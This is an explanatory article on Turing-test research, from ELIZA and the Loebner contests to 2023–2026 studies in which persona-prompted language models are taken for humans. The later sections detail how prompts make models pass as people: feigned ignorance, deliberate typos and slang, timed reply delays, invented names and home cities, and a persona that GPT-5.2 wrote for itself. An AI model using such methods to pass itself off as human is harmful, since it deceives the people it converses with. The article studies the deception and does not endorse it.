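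The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges placed it among the humans. It used much the same tricks as ELIZA. When a judge complained that it was trying to make things difficult and ended the sentence with "aren't you", the program repeated the sentence with the pronouns swapped, ending with "aren't i". Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic. Nonsense that would count as a failure in a conversation about Burgundy wines fits a whimsical one. A judge can overlook the dull replies and remember the occasional apt one.

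After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later in the conversation. He also suggested asking the same question several times. Both methods would have broken the rule against trickery.

Ten judges gave verdicts on six programs, and only eight of those 60 verdicts, or 13%, were wrong. Five of the eight concerned Weintraub's program, and a newspaper reported in a headline that a computer had fooled half of the human panel. Some of the errors may have come from the scoring. The committee had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and after the equipment failure there were exactly two, so a judge who classed a human as a machine had to class a program as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that the instructions could have forced this error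 in only two cases, and that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one of the humans.

One of those people, Cynthia Clay, talked about Shakespeare, and three judges took her for a computer. At least one thought no human could know so much about him. Mistaking a person for a computer is now called the *confederate effect*. Weintraub's program, by contrast, did well without answering anything in particular.

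The judges had tried ELIZA during their selection interviews and expected something better, so more than one said afterwards that the programs were disappointing. Half of the panel still took an ELIZA-like program for a person. Brief experience of such a program evidently did not prevent this mistake, at least when the rules forbade the questions that would have exposed the program.

### Eugene Goostman

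The Loebner contest later dropped its limits on topics, so programs needed other ways to hide their weaknesses. The 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and appealing for help over the internet, according to the article *Human-Computer Conversation*. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that fooled 33% of its judges in 2014, had a similar persona. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen had developed it since 2001 as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. Veselov explained that a boy of this age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". English would also be a foreign language for such a boy, which would explain his grammatical mistakes.

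The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a conversation in which he asked the program direct questions. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it could not choose right now and asked where he was from. It said that a camel has between two and four legs, perhaps three, and that a millipede has two, adding a joke about mutants from Chernobyl. When he asked about ants, it repeated its answer about camels. Any 13-year-old knows that Everest is bigger than a shoebox, and the boy's age and nationality explain none of these replies. A judge could make sense of them only by deciding that the boy was being silly on purpose.

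Thirty judges took part in the 2014 event, so the 33% who were fooled were ten people, and nine would have been exactly 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%. Nobody called it a pass when the same program fooled 29% of judges at a 2012 contest, although the two results are practically the same.

Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, who organised the 2014 event, declared that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Critics objected that Turing's 30% was a forecast, and that other programs had already scored higher. Weintraub's program had fooled five judges out of ten in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival in 2011. Warwick had anticipated the objection about earlier scores. In the press release announcing the result, he said that a true Turing test sets no topics or questions in advance, and that his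 event met this condition. This is a fair reason to discount the 1991 result, but it does not make the 2014 result strong. The judges could ask about anything, but the character the program played gave them a reason to excuse almost any answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that an untrained judge could easily be fooled, but that the constant deflection becomes obvious to anyone who knows how such programs work.

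### How much does the role explain?

Shieber calls the common method of making a program pass for a person "PARRY's finesse". The designer picks a character whose normal behaviour includes the mistakes that the program is bound to make. Judges can then attribute each mistake to the character, so it gives them no reason to stop believing that they are talking to a person.

The 1991 contest allows a rough check of Shieber's explanation, because six programs faced the same judges under the same rules. Judges mistook a program for a person eight times, and all eight errors involved three programs: Weintraub's whimsical talker, a program about problems in relationships, and a simulated seven-year-old. The programs that talked about Burgundy, dry martinis and small talk fooled no one. This fits Shieber's explanation, but it also shows that a role is not enough. The seven-year-old fooled only one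 judge out of ten, although its role gave it the best excuse for ignorance. Colby's own program, the one about relationships, fooled two. The small-talk program failed even though small talk requires little knowledge. The programs also differed in quality.

The judge's habit of making sense of things is the other half of the explanation. Shieber compares this habit to seeing ships in clouds and argues that it is not a defect, because people need to notice subtle patterns to learn and communicate. Ordinary conversation also depends on it, since people leave out most of what they mean and their listeners fill it in.

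According to Weizenbaum, speakers keep their picture of their partner as long as they can fit the replies to what they have assumed. A puzzling reply may even improve the picture, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. But when these excuses become too many or contradict each other, the speaker may abandon the whole picture at once. If Weizenbaum was right, judges should see through a simple program when they can press it with questions until its replies are hard to explain away. The 1991 rules prevented such questioning, and PARRY's interviewers had no reason to try it.

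### ELIZA in modern experiments

Recent studies have tested ELIZA under much less favourable conditions, in which judges know that the witness may be a machine and can ask whatever they like for five minutes. In the 2023 study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ELIZA ran with the DOCTOR script and had a pass rate of 22% in 171 games. Its pass rate was also 22% in the two-party study of 2024, and its win rate was 23% in the three-party games published in 2026.

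So when judges know what to look for and can probe, nearly four out of five recognize a program from the 1960s as a machine. Some of the others may have guessed, since some judges surely pay little attention. A judge who guesses will call ELIZA human half the time, so if 44% of judges guessed and the rest spotted the machine, the pass rate would be 22% without anyone being convinced. The share of people whom ELIZA persuades may therefore be well below a fifth, but it is probably not zero, because some judges in 2023 gave reasons for taking it for a person.

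ELIZA also did better in 2023 than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5's pass rate ranged from 5% to 20%, depending on the prompt. Even GPT-4 did worse than ELIZA with some prompts, one of which had a pass rate of only 6%.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* offers three reasons why some judges took ELIZA for a person. ELIZA lacks the traits by which people recognise a language model, such as long, eager answers. Its replies are mostly noncommittal, so they contain few outright errors. And some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model.

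ELIZA's 1966 script could make the program seem human by accident. A judge who asks a factual question beginning with "what" may get the reply "Why do you ask". The word "computer" ranks highest of all the script's keywords, so a judge who asks whether the witness is a computer may read "Do computers worry you". An AI assistant would try to help in both cases, whereas ELIZA's replies look more like those of a bored or irritable person. Judges in the 2023 study cited uncooperative behaviour as a reason for deciding that a witness was human.

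ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5 was small, however. ELIZA passed in 22% of 171 games and GPT-3.5 in 20% of 79, a difference that could easily be chance. Together, the four GPT-3.5 witnesses listed in the paper passed in about 16% of 149 games, which is still not clearly below ELIZA's rate. In players' first games, GPT-3.5 was ahead, with about 18% to ELIZA's 15%, though one had fewer than 60 games and the other fewer than 40. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 had a more successful persona prompt and passed in 50% of games, more than twice ELIZA's rate.

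The 2023 study cites ELIZA's success as some support for the view that the Turing test is not a sensitive measure of intelligence. That seems right for this comparison, since GPT-3.5 could write essays and computer code, unlike ELIZA. But with those prompts, GPT-3.5 lacked a manner that judges associated with people.

Judges generally got better at spotting AI witnesses with practice, but they called ELIZA human in about 24% of their later games, compared with 15% of their first. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but a rise is what one would expect if judges had learned from the GPT witnesses that machines write fluently and then talked to ELIZA, which did not.

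## How do judges' expectations change the verdict?

Two judges who notice the same things in a conversation can reasonably give opposite verdicts if one expects to meet many more machines than the other.

### One transcript, two verdicts

Suppose a witness misspells a word and makes a dry joke, and people in this test do so twice as often as the machines. These cues favour "human" two to one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them with what the judge believed beforehand:

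odds of a machine after the conversation = odds of a machine before it × ½

Suppose the cues in a conversation halve the odds that the witness is a machine. A judge who thinks half of all witnesses are machines starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 1 to 2, a one-third chance of a machine, and should answer "human". A judge who thinks 80% are machines starts at 4 to 1 and ends at 2 to 1, a two-thirds chance, and should answer "machine". Both have reasoned soundly, but at least one is wrong about the base rate. With cues of this strength, the right answer becomes "machine" once a judge expects more than two thirds of the witnesses to be machines.

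Stronger cues would bring the two judges together. If the cues favoured "human" by 20 to 1, the second judge would end at odds of 1 to 5 and answer "human" as well. Expectations therefore matter most when the machine is hard to detect, and signal detection theory shows how much. To be right as often as possible, a judge should place the cut-off above the midpoint between the two bell curves by this many standard deviations:

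ln(odds of a machine) / d'

For a judge who expects 80% machines, the numerator is ln 4, or 1.39. Against ELIZA, with a d' of 1.21, the best cut-off is 1.15 standard deviations above the midpoint, and the judge would accept as human about 29% of real people and 4% of ELIZA's conversations. Against GPT-4, with a d' of 0.34, the best cut-off is about four standard deviations above the midpoint. Practically no witness reaches that level, so the judge would do best to answer "machine" every time.

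### A public test that ran short of people

The 2023 online test described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* ran into this problem. The experimenters recruited 1,979 unpaid players through social media, who played 6,845 games on a public website. Each player entered a waiting room, and the site randomly paired them with a person or a machine. When it paired two people, one became the judge and the other the witness. A player paired with a machine was always the judge. Games with machines began after the average wait of the last five human matches, so that judges couldn't identify a machine by the length of the wait. But if no other player arrived within about 45 seconds, the site paired the waiting player with a machine.

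At quiet times a player could therefore meet one machine after another, and feedback from players suggested that they came to expect this. The experimenters dropped 2,104 games (31%) because the judge had met only machines in their last three games. In the dropped games, the judge might have answered "machine" because of what they had learned about the website rather than what the witness wrote.

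Of the 4,730 games that remained, only 793 had a human witness, so the witness was still a machine in 83% of them. A judge who knew this should have answered "human" only when the cues favoured it by about five to one.

The experimenters report that judges were generally biased towards "machine", and they suggest two reasons. Players may have assumed that few people were online, which was correct, or they may have strongly disliked being deceived. Such a dislike would lower the probability at which a judge should answer "machine". Someone who thinks that being fooled by a machine is twice as bad as insulting a person by calling them one should answer "machine" whenever its probability is above one third, instead of one half. Either reason would produce more verdicts of "machine", so the verdicts alone can't show which explains the bias.

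In 308 first games with human witnesses, judges called the witness human 63% of the time, close to the 66% for all 793 games. These judges had not met any machines in earlier games, so they must have already had most of their distrust when they came to the site.

With practice, players got better at recognising both machines and people, so they seem to have learned something about the difference rather than simply become more suspicious. Suspicion alone would have led them to accuse more people as they caught more machines. This finding mostly describes the keener players, since 47% of participants played only once.

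### People taken for machines

The *confederate effect* gets its name from the Loebner contests, which called their hidden human witnesses confederates. One much-discussed case comes from the 2003 contest, in which nine judges each had five-minute conversations with two people and eight programs. Machines made up 80% of the witnesses, as in the example above, but the organisers told the judges only that there was at least one human and at least one machine.

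The judges scored each witness from 1, "definitely a machine", to 5, "definitely a human". Shah and Henry report in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* that the woman averaged 3.87 and the man 3.67, both below the score for "probably a human". One judge gave the man a 1 and gave Jabberwock, the program that won the prize for most human-like machine, a 4.

The man told this judge he had lived in the area for 17 years. When the judge asked which bus he would take to the university, the man replied "Any old bus" and asked the judge the same question. A program that knew no bus routes would have had to give a similar answer.

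Shah and Henry gave four conversations from the contest to 99 new readers, 46 of them children aged 8 to 12 and the rest undergraduates. Each read one transcript and judged both speakers. Of the 25 who read the conversation about buses, only 4 thought the man was a machine, while 19 thought the judge was. Of the 31 who read another of the man's conversations, 19 called him a machine. One 11-year-old called him a machine "because he knows a lot", which had also counted against the Shakespeare expert in 1991.

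These percentages can't be used as error rates. Shah and Henry chose three of the four conversations because a judge had already taken the person for a machine. They also began each session by discussing the film *I, Robot*, which may have led the readers to think about machines. The two conversations still show that the same person can seem human in one conversation and mechanical in another.

Lortie and Guitton (2011), in *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, searched the Loebner records for more cases. They found nine human witnesses, in four contests, whom at least one judge had taken for a machine. These included the two from 2003, one of whom received three wrong verdicts out of nine and the other two out of nine. The nine witnesses were taken for machines in 16 of their 57 conversations, or 28%. The rate for all human witnesses must have been lower, because Lortie and Guitton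 selected only people who had been misjudged at least once, and no judge made this mistake in six other contests with usable records.

Lortie and Guitton also found that judges who decided on "machine" had been much more aggressive than those who decided on "human", whereas the witnesses behaved about the same in both cases. A judge's suspicion may therefore affect the conversation as well as the verdict. A suspicious judge may become hostile, the witness may then answer curtly, and the curt answers may seem to confirm the suspicion. But judges may also have turned hostile because something the witness wrote annoyed them, and 16 conversations are too few to show whether the suspicion or the hostility came first.

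Their other conclusion, that judges who ask more questions are more likely to answer "human", has less support. Judges asked significantly more questions than witnesses in the same conversations, as one would expect, but the significant difference was not between judges who reached different verdicts.

Shah later studied the effect with Kevin Warwick, the organiser of the 2014 event. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* reproduces full transcripts from tests at Bletchley Park in June 2012 in which judges took people for machines. Warwick and Shah also examined conversations from tests at the Royal Society in London that left the judge unsure which witness was which.

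*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* gives another example. A judge talking to Eugene Goostman and a man at the same time asked both to guess whether the judge was male or female. The program replied "I like talking to girls!" and soon asked where the judge lived. The man replied "you have to be male or female". The judge concluded that the program was a teenager whose first language was not English, and was certain that the man was a machine. The judge could easily imagine a person who would give the program's odd replies, but the man's sensible reply gave the judge no picture of who he was.

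### Why do only about two thirds of real people pass?

In two-party tests with language models, judges regularly mistake a large minority of people for machines. They correctly identified people as human 66% of the time in the 2023 public test, 67% in the 2024 study and 73% in *Human or Not?*.

Jones and colleagues think that these rates reflect what judges assume about machines. When AI systems are poor, people are easy to recognise because machines can rarely give a sensible reply. As judges come to think that machines can reply sensibly too, they no longer treat a sensible reply as strong evidence of a human, and they mistake more people for machines.

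Signal detection theory predicts the same thing. An ideal judge who expects equal numbers of people and machines puts the cut-off at the midpoint and accepts a share Φ(d'/2) of real people as human. That share is 93% if machines are very easy to spot (d' = 3), 73% if they are as detectable as ELIZA, and 57% if they are as detectable as GPT-4 was in 2024. The share falls because the midpoint moves closer to the human curve, even though the people are the same in all three cases and the judge has no bias.

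The verdict depends on how good the judge *thinks* machines are. A judge who has heard that chatbots now write just like people may suspect an ordinary person of being a machine, even in a test where the only machine is ELIZA.

There is little evidence for a fall over time. The rates of 66%, 67% and 73%, and the 71% in the student replication, show no steady decline, but they cover only a couple of years and come from different groups of judges. The Loebner records go back further, and the six contests without a misjudged person fit the idea that people used to be easier to recognise. However, the Loebner judges compared several witnesses, and the scoring rules changed from year to year.

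Some human witnesses in the 2023 test pretended to be machines for fun, which could also have lowered the rate at which judges recognised humans as human. But that rate was hardly any higher for the paid witnesses of 2024, so joking is unlikely to explain much of the third of cases in which judges took humans for machines.

### Experiments that change what people expect

In all these comparisons, judges who differ in their expectations may also differ in other ways. A few experimenters have therefore changed judges' expectations directly.

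In *Pragmatics in human-computer conversation*, Saygin and Cicekli (2002) studied how people react when a program breaks ordinary rules of conversation, such as staying relevant and giving the right amount of information. Their survey used 14 excerpts from 1990s Loebner contests and 87 adult readers. One questionnaire asked which rules each speaker had broken, without mentioning computers. The other identified the program and asked how human-like it seemed. One group of 44 readers completed the neutral questionnaire first, while the other 43 knew about the programs from the start.

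Readers who did not yet know about the programs noticed that something was wrong but looked for human explanations. They wrote that a speaker seemed confused, mentally ill or on drugs, and three of them independently took one program for a child. In terms of Bayes' theorem, their prior odds that a speaker was a machine were close to zero, so even very strange replies did not make that explanation likely.

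Their first impression also affected how they later rated the programs. In one excerpt, a program playing a janitor swore and complained that people always blame the cleaners for thefts. Of the readers who had first met it without warning, 98% agreed that it was human-like, compared with 78% of those who had known from the start. But the readers who had not been warned found poor programs slightly less human-like than the others did. When a judge asked one program whether it could type faster, it replied that men can run faster than women on average. This program seemed human-like to 5% of the unwarned readers and 12% of the others. Readers who have been puzzled by a conversation may be less forgiving once they learn the reason. The order of the questionnaires did not reverse the general opinion on any of the 14 excerpts.

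Warning readers about the program also drew their attention away from the person. In the janitor excerpt, 34% of the unwarned readers thought the human speaker had said something false or unsupported, compared with 5% of the warned readers.

Both groups knew which speaker was the program when they rated it, so the figures measure how human it seems to people who know it is a program, not whether people can tell. The first group had also read the excerpts before, which may explain part of the difference.

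A more elaborate method is to give a chatbot a human body. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) trained women to repeat aloud a chatbot's words as they heard them through an earpiece, and called the combination an "echoborg". In three experiments with ten-minute conversations, they compared echoborgs with the same kind of chatbot on a screen. The chatbots were older programs such as Cleverbot, which is far weaker than current language models.

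| What participants expected | What Corti and Gillespie counted | Text on a screen | Echoborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human and one chatbot | Judges who picked the human correctly | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| A chatbot's words, or a person imitating a chatbot | Participants who thought a person was imitating | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| An ordinary chat with another participant | Participants who said they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

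In the first experiment, the judges knew that the two women in front of them were only repeating what others had written. The women's appearance was therefore no evidence of who had produced the words, and most judges didn't treat it as evidence. The difference between 21 out of 21 and 18 out of 20 could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, participants did not know about the earpiece, and the words always came from Cleverbot. Because people expected strange replies under both descriptions, they couldn't use strangeness to decide. Most who read the replies on a screen chose the chatbot, and most who faced a woman thought she was making up her own words.

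In the third, nobody mentioned machines. Afterwards an interviewer asked participants whether anything had seemed suspicious. Two thirds of those who had read the replies on a screen said they had been talking to a computer, but only 15% of those who had met an echoborg did. Of the 20 people who had met an echoborg, 15 thought the woman had been acting or reciting a script. *The Body That Speaks*, a later overview of this research, adds that some people thought an echoborg had a personality disorder. Like the unwarned readers in the survey, they noticed something odd but explained it in a way that assumed their partner was human.

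### Verdicts and ratings can move separately

Corti and Gillespie also asked participants in two of the experiments to rate how human-like their partner seemed, from 1 to 10. In the first, the chatbot's average rating was 2.1 on a screen and 4.1 when a woman spoke its words, although judges identified it as a chatbot almost as reliably when she spoke. In the third, the ratings were nearly the same, 3.0 on a screen and 2.7 for the echoborg, although far fewer people thought the echoborg's words came from a machine. People can therefore find a partner fairly human-like when they know it is a machine, or mechanical when they believe it is a person.

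For this reason, experiments on how expectations affect trust or empathy do not show how they affect identification. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues used *priming*, which means giving people information in advance to shape their later reactions. They told some people that an AI had caring motives, others that it was manipulative and a third group that it had no motives, then had them all talk to the same conversational AI. People who perceived a caring motive also found the AI more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

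All the participants knew that they were talking to an AI, so their ratings don't show whether a caring machine is more likely to pass for a person. The result also depends on grouping people by the motive they perceived, which may not be the one they had read about. Some may have liked the AI first and then concluded that it cared about them.

The team told MIT News that a description of the AI changes how people behave towards it, which in turn changes the AI's replies. The Bayes example leaves this out, since its two judges read the same finished transcript. In a live conversation, two judges with different expectations will soon have different transcripts.

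The simplest way to manipulate expectations is to tell some people that their partner is a human and others that it is a bot. Researchers at an American university did this with 134 undergraduates who talked to a partner in a virtual environment, and the label made no noticeable difference to their impressions. However, the students found a partner with a barely human-looking image less credible and less likeable than one with a very human-looking image or no image. Telling people what their partner is can affect only how they rate it, because they no longer have to judge whether it is human.

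### Are people better at detecting machines in a laboratory?

Judges in a human-or-machine test know that they may be talking to a machine, and their only task is to find out. People who chat online usually assume that they are talking to a human and are thinking about something else. Jones and colleagues conclude that AI systems could probably deceive people in everyday life at least as often as they did in the study.

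The echoborg experiments give some support to this view. All 21 judges who were looking for a chatbot on a screen found it, but only 14 of the 21 people who had been told nothing mentioned one. The comparison is rough because only the first group could compare the chatbot with a real person. Corti and Gillespie also point out that people in a laboratory may suspect that something is being hidden from them, so even the second group was probably more alert than people are at home.

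Detecting AI in everyday life is also harder because people often read conversations they aren't part of and can't ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, people who read transcripts were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, and did worse than chance overall.

A laboratory test can make people look worse at recognising other people than they are in everyday life. Suppose that one in twenty strangers on a website is a machine, and that a conversation contains cues that are four times as likely to come from a machine as from a person. The chance that the stranger is a machine is then only 4 in 23, or about 17%, so the user should treat the stranger as human. A judge in a test where half the witnesses are machines should put the chance at 80% after the same conversation. The everyday user will miss more machines but will accuse far fewer people. The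 finding that judges take a third of real people for machines therefore does not mean that internet users do the same.

Expectations affect what people ask as well as the cut-off they use. A judge can ask a witness to do a sum, explain a joke or prove that it is human. Someone who assumes that a stranger is a person has no reason to ask for any of this and would seem rude if they did. Without such questions the conversation contains less evidence, so d' is likely to be lower than in the laboratory. Researchers therefore probably can't measure d' in an experiment and use it to work out everyday error rates for any base rate, as they could if the cut-off were the only difference.

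## How often are recent models taken for people, and how much does the persona matter?

In Jones and Bergen's three-party study, the persona prompt decided whether judges usually picked the machine or the person.

### The three-party study

Jones and Bergen released their first results in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the full study in May 2026. They ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then repeated it with 158 paid participants from Prolific. They preregistered both experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before they collected the data.

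Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge had five minutes, saw the two conversations side by side and sent the first message in each. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. The judge gave a verdict and a reason for it, and marked their confidence on a slider. Participants did not learn after a round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to improve.

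The machines formed four groups, and each judge met one machine from each group. The first group contained ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona, and the second contained GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona. The third was LLaMa with the persona, and the fourth was GPT-4.5 with the same persona, so each judge met the persona twice, once with each model. No judge met the same machine twice, so each game in a row of the table below comes from a different judge. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games.

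| Machine | Persona | Games won | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 185 of 254 | 72.8% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 139 of 247 | 56.3% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 47 of 123 | 38.2% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 50 of 141 | 35.5% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | – | 31 of 133 | 23.3% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o | No | 27 of 125 | 21.6% | 15–30% |

These figures combine the two groups of participants, although the students were better judges than the Prolific participants.

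The persona added 37 points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 points to LLaMa's. Without it, the two models had similar win rates, and GPT-4.5 was a little easier to detect than GPT-4 had been in 2024. Judges' sensitivity (d') to GPT-4.5 fell from about 0.5 without the persona to about −0.9 with it.

Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between GPT-4.5 without the persona and ELIZA in either group of participants. With the groups combined, GPT-4.5's 12-point lead is probably real (p is about 0.03), but small.

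GPT-4o had no persona in this study and did no better than ELIZA. In the student replication of the two-party study, it had a persona and its pass rate was slightly above that of real people, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. The comparison is rough because the judges were different, but it suggests that a persona helps GPT-4o about as much as it helped GPT-4.5.

### What the prompts contained

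The models that had win rates of 36% and 38% without a persona still had other help. Both versions of the prompt contained recent news, a description of the interface, the instructions that human participants received, and facts that the participants would share, such as the pay in the Prolific experiment and the current psychology courses in the student one. If the prompt had left out these instructions and shared facts, a judge could have exposed the machine by asking about something every participant knew. The software also delayed the models' messages, as in the 2024 study, and adjusted the delay for the length of the previous message.

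The persona version added the young, introverted character. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models, in which it did best with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. The main experiments used new games, so luck in the exploratory study can't have inflated the 73%. But that was the result for the best character the researchers had found, and an average one would presumably have done worse.

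In the 2023 public test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the software delayed the machine's replies to make them seem human. It waited about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 40-character message took at least 13 seconds to arrive. It also added time for reading the judge's message and a short random pause for thinking. Some judges gave slow replies as a reason for answering "human", about equally often for machines and for people, which suggests that the delays were realistic.

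The software also gave the model a common American first name, a home city, one or more languages and the local time. It favoured cities that many visitors came from and where people were likely to be awake and online, and never chose one where it was four in the morning. The model also had instructions to guess if someone asked about the weather, and not to recognise languages that its character did not speak.

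### The prompts of 2023

The 2023 test also includes the widest comparison of prompts. The experimenters built 45 witnesses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by varying the character, the number of spelling mistakes and other settings. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% with the worst prompt they reported to 50% with the best, called Dragon.

The top of this range is much more certain than the bottom. Dragon played 855 games, whereas the 6% comes from one success in 18 games and is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The software selected witnesses more often if they had done well so far, so a prompt with an unlucky start had few further games in which to recover. The true range is probably narrower than 44 points, but it is still wide, since another GPT-4 prompt passed only 31% of its 446 games.

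In three comparisons, the experimenters kept the character the same and changed only how many spelling and grammar errors the model was to make.

| Character | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sardonic | None: 20% of 90 games | Few: 24% of 90 games |
| Casual, first version | Some: 12% of 16 games | Many: 39% of 90 games |
| Casual, second version | Few: 35% of 57 games | Some: 50% of 854 games |

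In each comparison, the prompt with more errors had the higher pass rate. The gap for the sardonic character could easily be chance, and the first casual version with fewer errors played only 16 games, so the last row is the best evidence. But more errors are not always better. Dragon, the second casual version with "some" errors, beat the first version with "many". The experimenters had made only small edits between the two versions, mainly to make the character less informal, and similar edits to other prompts did not help.

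With Dragon's prompt but a lower *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, GPT-4 passed in 30% of 80 games instead of 50%. Temperature made almost no difference with the sardonic character. The experimenters concluded that it was often hard to tell why a prompt worked.

### Why it helps to seem ignorant

Dragon describes someone who doesn't know much, is bad at maths, and speaks only the languages listed. Pretending to be ignorant helps a model pass as human because judges are aware that current models can answer far more questions than any one person.

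Suppose a judge asks a question that 40% of people can answer and every language model can. A correct answer makes the odds that the witness is a machine 2.5 times as high, and "no idea" proves that the witness is human. But if a prompt makes the machine say "no idea" 60% of the time, each answer is as likely to come from a machine as from a person, and the judge learns nothing from the question.

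A persona that knows little also has little to explain, so its replies can be short. The 2023 prompts included an instruction to keep most messages under 30 characters. A reply such as "no idea lol" gives a judge very little to examine, whereas a helpful paragraph has the tone and structure that people associate with AI assistants.

Jones and Bergen found that judges who cited a witness's lack of knowledge as the reason for their choice were among the most accurate, so real people still showed their ignorance more clearly than the machines did. This result covers all the machines, including those without a persona, so it does not show how well the persona hid the difference.

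A machine can also overplay its persona. In the 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, the most common reasons judges gave for calling a witness a machine included a forced persona and an overly informal style, and they gave these reasons for real people as well as for the GPT models. To avoid this, Dragon tells the model to use slang and misspellings sparingly, especially at the start of a conversation, because a person takes time to relax with a stranger.

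The persona misleads language models too, so its effect doesn't depend only on a human weakness for slang and typing errors. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party study and asked AI systems to pick the one with the human witness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 96% of the pairs in which the machine was a language model without a persona, and in 59% of those in which it had one. The original judges were right in 69% and 40% of the same games, respectively. However, GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how likely a language model would be to produce a given wording, did about equally well with and without the persona.

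### Who deserves the credit?

On one reading of these results, the people who wrote the prompt did some of the work of making the model seem human. Their persona, a casual young person who is bad at maths, excuses short answers, errors and a lack of interest, much as the characters of PARRY and Eugene Goostman excused those programs' failings. The writers also knew things about judges that the model had not worked out for itself. Jones and colleagues developed the 2024 prompt step by step, after studying the transcripts and verdicts of the 2023 games. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

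On the other reading, the model already has the ability and the prompt only brings it out. Jones and Bergen take this view. They point out that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some form of instruction, and that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train a model to act like a person without a prompt. That is true, but someone would still have to choose the behaviour to train, so it does not show whose knowledge made the machine convincing.

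A better argument for the model is that its prompt contains so little. The designers of PARRY and Eugene Goostman had to write the replies as well as the character. The Dragon prompt, which ELIZA could not have used, supplies a few slang words but no replies, so the model has to improvise answers to questions nobody foresaw.

Models can perform differently with the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the result. In 2023, GPT-4 passed in 50% of its games with the Dragon prompt, while GPT-3.5 passed in only 4 out of 28. In the three-party study, GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMa with the same persona, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The 2024 study is an exception, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well with an adapted version of Dragon. A good prompt may sometimes be enough for a weaker model to match a stronger one.

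Jones and Bergen also argue that a machine can't win a three-party test with superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it competes against. This would be convincing if judges weighed everything a witness wrote, but the reason they gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style. A judge who relies on style may pick the machine just because it writes more casually than the human witness. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses, who had no coaching, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them, like the model, to play an introverted 19-year-old and use slang. Testing this would be useful because it would compare a coached machine with coached people.

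The win rates with a persona prompt are the relevant ones for someone worried about deception, because a fraudster can copy a published prompt or write a similar one. Someone who wants to know what a model understands about people can learn more from the win rates without a persona, which were well below half.

### A prompt written by the model

A test in Finland has since let the model write its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people play a three-party game in Finnish against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in May 2026. The researchers told the model they were organising a Turing test about language and culture, and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model respond credibly. They used that prompt in every game.

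GPT-5.2 produced a persona much like the American researchers'. Its prompt describes a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, forgets details, dodges some questions and does not try to seem clever or helpful. It recommends incomplete sentences and small hesitations, and warns against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval.

Judges had to ask at least three questions before their final verdict, and they saw the two answers to each question side by side. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would beat chance, partly because models train on much less Finnish than English and partly because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to be counted.

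Judges often relied on the informal language that the prompt had asked for. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 assessments after individual questions, and only 2 of those were correct. This supports the suspicion that judges can pick a model over a real person because of its style alone.

The result weakens the claim that a human has to work out what will convince a judge, at least for 2026 models. Segersven and Henttonen did not test whether GPT-5.2 would pass without a persona. GPT-5.2 wrote the prompt in a separate step, so it could plan a character before any conversation began. The American models without a persona had to start replying at once, so they may have lacked a plan more than an understanding of people. GPT-5.2 may also have learned what convinces judges from published accounts of earlier tests.

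Another weakness of the experiment is that it produced only 33 decided verdicts, so the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. The researchers also added an instruction to the model's prompt to match the length of the human's answer each time. This stopped judges from using length as a clue, but an impostor in an ordinary chat would not know how long the human's answer was.

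### Which models have faced human judges?

GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest model with published results from live typed conversations with human judges. The earlier GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute replication. The other recent models with results are GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B. All of these models except LLaMa come from OpenAI.

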